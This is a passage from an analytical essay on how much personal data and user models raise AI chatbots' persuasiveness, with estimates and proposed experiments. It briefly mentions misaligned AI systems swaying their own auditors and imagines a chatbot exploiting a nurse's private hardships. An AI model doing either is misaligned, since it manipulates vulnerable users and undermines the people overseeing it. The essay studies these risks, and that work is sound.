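The evidence on prediction suggests that *r* is low. GPT-5.5 picked the Reddit reply that had changed the writer's mind 59% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 if predictions and responses are normally distributed. If *r* is 0.28, a perfect user model would gain about 1.5 points. But GPT-5.5 probably succeeded partly by spotting replies that would have persuaded anyone, so the *r* that matters here could be nearer 0.1. A perfect model would then gain about 4 points, still less than the 6.5 points by which the most persuasive conditions in the *Science* experiments beat the average conversation.

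### Evidence for a real limit

Personalization helps only if the best message differs from person to person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides a test of this for two very different styles of persuasion, an AI's long, factual replies and human persuaders' shorter ones. The AI was significantly more persuasive in 45 of 49 groups defined by characteristics such as demographics, politics and psychology. A campaign that knew which group someone belonged to would therefore nearly always choose the AI's style. This is good evidence about groups, but individuals within a group could still differ.

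One prompt in the *Science* experiments comes closer to testing whether it helps to choose a strategy for each person. It described six strategies, including storytelling and moral arguments, and let the chatbot use any or none of them, so the chatbot could tell one person a story and give another statistics. The prompt that always emphasized facts beat this prompt and every other by at least 0.9 points. Perhaps facts work best on nearly everyone, or perhaps the chatbot often picked the wrong strategy.

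If reading a listener well made a big difference, people who are good at it should stand out as persuaders. The study with expert persuaders included 275 people, some of them world debating champions. Persuasive effects varied little between individuals of the same class of persuader, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points, pooled across classes. But they were typing to strangers, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, so even the most perceptive could learn little about their listeners.

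The three methods of using personal data also produced similar gains. If poor technique were the main obstacle, a reward model should have done clearly better than a few lines in a prompt, but it didn't. But the methods used much the same data, so their similar results are only weak evidence of what richer data would add.

In the study with expert persuaders, 48% of the people who initially opposed the AI's position supported it after talking with the AI, so about half did not. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. Such limits would apply to both generic and personalized messages. They don't imply that personalization adds little, because a better argument could have the most effect on the people who weren't persuaded.

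Simon (2026), who researches the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a broader case for limits in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He notes that personalizing answers "did not do very much" in the *Science* experiments. He thinks that being persuasive is the easy part, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

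A good user model may help most with getting people's attention, though. The experiments couldn't measure this because they paid people to take part. Suppose 10% of voters would start a conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and a personalized invitation raises this to 12%. If the conversation moves each of them 8.5 points, the average effect across all voters rises from 0.85 to 1.02 points, a 20% increase, compared with 5% from personalizing the conversation. The campaign would have more influence because it reached more people, but the conversation would have the same effect on each of them.

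### Evidence that user models are still weak

Nine facts and a short explanation of one opinion reveal little about a person. A friend knows far more, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. That could be because friends know what to say, or because people trust them. An AI with a detailed file on someone would have the knowledge, but the person might not trust it.

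The messages in the *Science* experiments may also have been too similar for choosing between them to help much. The reward model picked from drafts that all followed the same strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the most advanced models wrote especially similar drafts. If people's responses to each of 12 drafts have a standard deviation of 1 point and correlate at 0.9 between drafts, a user model with *r* = 0.3 gains only about 0.15 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say that a reward model that could also choose between strategies would probably do better.

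Some evidence from outside chatbot research suggests that models can predict differences in how people respond. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) describes a model that predicted whose belief in climate change an advertising campaign would strengthen or weaken. Its predictions held up on people it had not trained on, and party, ethnicity and age were the most useful characteristics. This is a clear exception to the pattern of groups moving in parallel. A campaign could use the model to target its advertising away from people who would react badly, but that would not show whether a different message would have persuaded them.

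*Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (2022) compared responses to different interventions. Researchers trained a system to decide who should get a nudge to think about accuracy and who should get something else, such as Facebook's tips for spotting false news. They tested it on 10,531 users in a separate stage. Its ranking of who would benefit more from the nudge than from the tips had a weighted average benefit of 3.7 percentage points in intentions to share false posts, compared with choosing the same number of people at random. This doesn't show that the system beat giving everyone the better intervention.

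### Messages that would work on only one person

All these estimates of how much responses vary come from messages that somebody has already written and tested. A machine that understood people far better than humans do might write messages that nobody has thought of, each useful for a single person.

Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her poor sleep, her burnout and the cost of her divorce. The short-staffed hospital offers extra shifts at reduced pay, and she asks the chatbot whether to accept. Its information about her exhaustion and overdue bills indicates which argument might sway her either way. The same argument might not sway most of her colleagues, or even her a month later.

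Small average effects can't rule this out. Suppose a message moves one person in 1,000 by 30 points and has no effect on anyone else. It raises average opinion by 0.03 points, far too little for a trial to detect. The standard deviation of its effects is about 0.95 points, no more than the variation in the second row of the table. Now suppose there are 1,000 such messages, each moving a different person. Matching them perfectly would produce a gain of almost 30 points, but the formula, which assumes a normal distribution, would predict only about 3.

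A persuader couldn't find these messages by testing them on a crowd. It would have to predict very accurately, from what it knew about the nurse, which argument would move her. If it could narrow the choice no further than ten messages, it would average only 3 points.

The evidence that such messages exist is indirect. The conversations about conspiracy theories had large effects and addressed people's own reasons, but no experiment has shown how much of the effect depended on addressing those reasons. In the *Science* experiments, the personal data given to the chatbot in advance included people's written reasons, and it added little. That is weak evidence against the idea, since people could also state their reasons during the conversation.

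Timing is even less well studied. The effects of the 2016 presidential advertisements did not clearly vary from week to week, but those experiments tested the same weeks for everyone. They did not test reaching one person on the day she gets an unexpected bill. *Sensed but Not Told* comes closest to testing whether responding to someone's momentary state helps, but its 24 participants are too few to show how large the benefit might be.

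*Tailored to you* gave one group's chatbot much richer information about its users than the political experiments did, using a survey that took a median of 26 minutes. That group rated their chatbot 0.79 standard deviations higher than the control group did on how well it knew them, but not clearly higher on competence or usefulness. A detailed profile can evidently make people feel known without making them value the advice more. However, the chatbot wasn't trying to change anyone's opinion.

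Whether messages written for one person would persuade more therefore remains open, mostly because nobody has tested this well. The lack of good tests is a reason not to treat 0.43 points as a permanent limit, but it isn't evidence that a superhuman user model would succeed.

### What would still constrain a perfect user model

People's responses depend partly on things that no profile contains, such as whether they slept badly or their phone rang halfway through. If passing influences like these account for half the variance in how someone responds to one argument rather than another, a user model that captured everything stable about that person could reach an *r* of at most 0.71. With eight messages and *s* = 1, the gain would be 1.0 points instead of 1.42. Live signals might recover some of the difference, but only if they arrived before the persuader had to choose a message.

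Distrust could cancel the gain from personalization. If a generic conversation moves people 8.5 points and a perfectly personalized one would move them 9.9, distrust would only have to reduce the personalized effect by about 14% to erase the advantage. After five days in *Tailored to you*, both personalized groups rated seeking advice from chatbots as less acceptable than the control group did, by 0.23 standard deviations with memories and 0.16 with a survey profile. Neither group found its chatbot creepier than the control group did, so the reaction was fairly mild. It would probably be stronger if a persuader used a secret from someone's private life.

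Rival persuaders can also buy the same technology. If both sides in a referendum use equally good user models on the same voters, their gains roughly cancel. For a lasting advantage, one side would need better data or a better model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that companies supplying the best systems could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

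Later messages and forgetting reduce what remains. If a personalization gain of 1.4 points faded as much as the AI's effect did in that study, about 0.2 points would be left after five to ten months.

A listener who updates her beliefs correctly limits even a persuader who knows her perfectly, as the prosecutor's 50% conviction rate with known judges illustrated. Real listeners are easier to mislead. In the study with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. But a persuader could exploit this by telling everyone the same falsehoods, so gullibility can raise the ceiling on persuasion without making personalization more valuable.

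### Averages and individuals

Personalization can raise the average effect of a campaign without moving any individual further than a generic message could. In the first housing example, matching raised the average from 4 points to 6, but renters would have moved just as far if the campaign had sent message A to everyone.

To persuade someone more than any generic message could, a persuader needs a message it would not have written without knowing about that person, like the imagined argument to the nurse. If such messages exist for only a few people, the highest effect on those people could rise a lot while the average effect across everyone barely changes.

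An average gain of 0.43 points could come from very different effects on individuals. Personal data might add 0.43 points for everyone, or 43 points for one person in 100 and nothing for the others. It might also add 5 points for 30% of people and subtract about 1.5 points for the rest. In that case, a persuader who could identify the 30% and used personal data only with them would gain an average of 1.5 points across the whole audience.

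A party trying to win a national election cares mostly about the average effect, while a fraudster, or a lobbyist with one minister to convince, cares about the largest effect they can have on a particular person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mentions the risk that AI systems with misaligned objectives could sway the people responsible for auditing them. Those auditors would also be a few identifiable people, so the average gain in a survey of thousands would be a poor guide to the risk.

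The *Science* experiments may already contain enough data to test for very large gains in a small minority. They included more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, about half of them personalized. Suppose 5% of people who talk to a generic chatbot move by more than 40 points. If personal data added 43 points for one person in 100, the share would be roughly half a percentage point higher in personalized conversations. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.15 percentage points, so the difference should be detectable. Researchers could not detect gains this large if they occurred in only one person in 10,000.

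### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would vary how much the persuader knows. Researchers could give the same chatbot no personal data, basic demographics, a person's reasons, a two-hour interview, or months of messages shared with consent. If weak user models are the problem, the gain should grow as the data improve. With *s* = 1, raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 would add another 0.43 points, and researchers would need about 19,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Raising *r* from 0.3 to nearly 1 would add about a point, and they would need only about 3,500 people in each group.

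If extra data about users did not increase the gain from personalization, the result would be ambiguous unless the researchers also checked that the data had improved the model's predictions of which message would work better. If the predictions improved but the gain did not, that would be strong evidence against weak user models as the explanation. If neither improved, the data might contain nothing useful or the model might be unable to use them.

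Swapping messages between people could show how detailed a user model needs to be. Each participant would read one of four messages, chosen at random: one written for her, one written for someone with the same age, party and education, one written for a very different person, or the best generic message. If messages written for demographic matches worked as well as participants' own, the finer details in the profiles would have added nothing. If participants' own messages worked better than both those and the generic one, the user model would have captured something specific to the individual.

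Researchers could also study the same people repeatedly. A participant might discuss 20 issues over several weeks, ten with a personalized chatbot and ten with a generic one, in random order. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for earlier opinions, the estimated gain from personalization for one person would have a standard error of 6.7 points, which is too imprecise to say much about that person. But with 1,000 participants, researchers could tell whether the true gains varied between people with a standard deviation of 3 points.

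Repeated trials would also show whether a chatbot gets better at persuading someone as it learns from its failures. These trials need a generic chatbot as a control. In *Tailored to you*, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful as the days passed. Without the control group, researchers might have credited personalization with changes that came from familiarity.

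Finally, researchers could repeat one experiment with each new generation of models, keeping the issues, the kind of participants and the personal data the same. If weak user models are limiting the gain from personalization, that gain should rise as models get better at predicting individual responses. If people respond alike, generic messages may become more persuasive while the gain stays near 0.4 points. The *Science* experiments covered only about five months, which is too short to show a trend. The study with expert persuaders used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it varied the speed and length of the AI's replies, not what the AI knew about the listener.

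Each of these experiments needs a strong generic version of the same model. Dalmiere and colleagues plan to personalize the messages from every model they test and give neutral, non-personalized texts only to the control group. Their study could show which model persuades best with personal data, but it can't measure how much the data add to persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* recommends that experiments on AI persuasion include an untailored assistant and measure what people decide as well as what they think. In its own experiment, the cues that changed how much people were persuaded did not detectably change how much they relied on the assistant.
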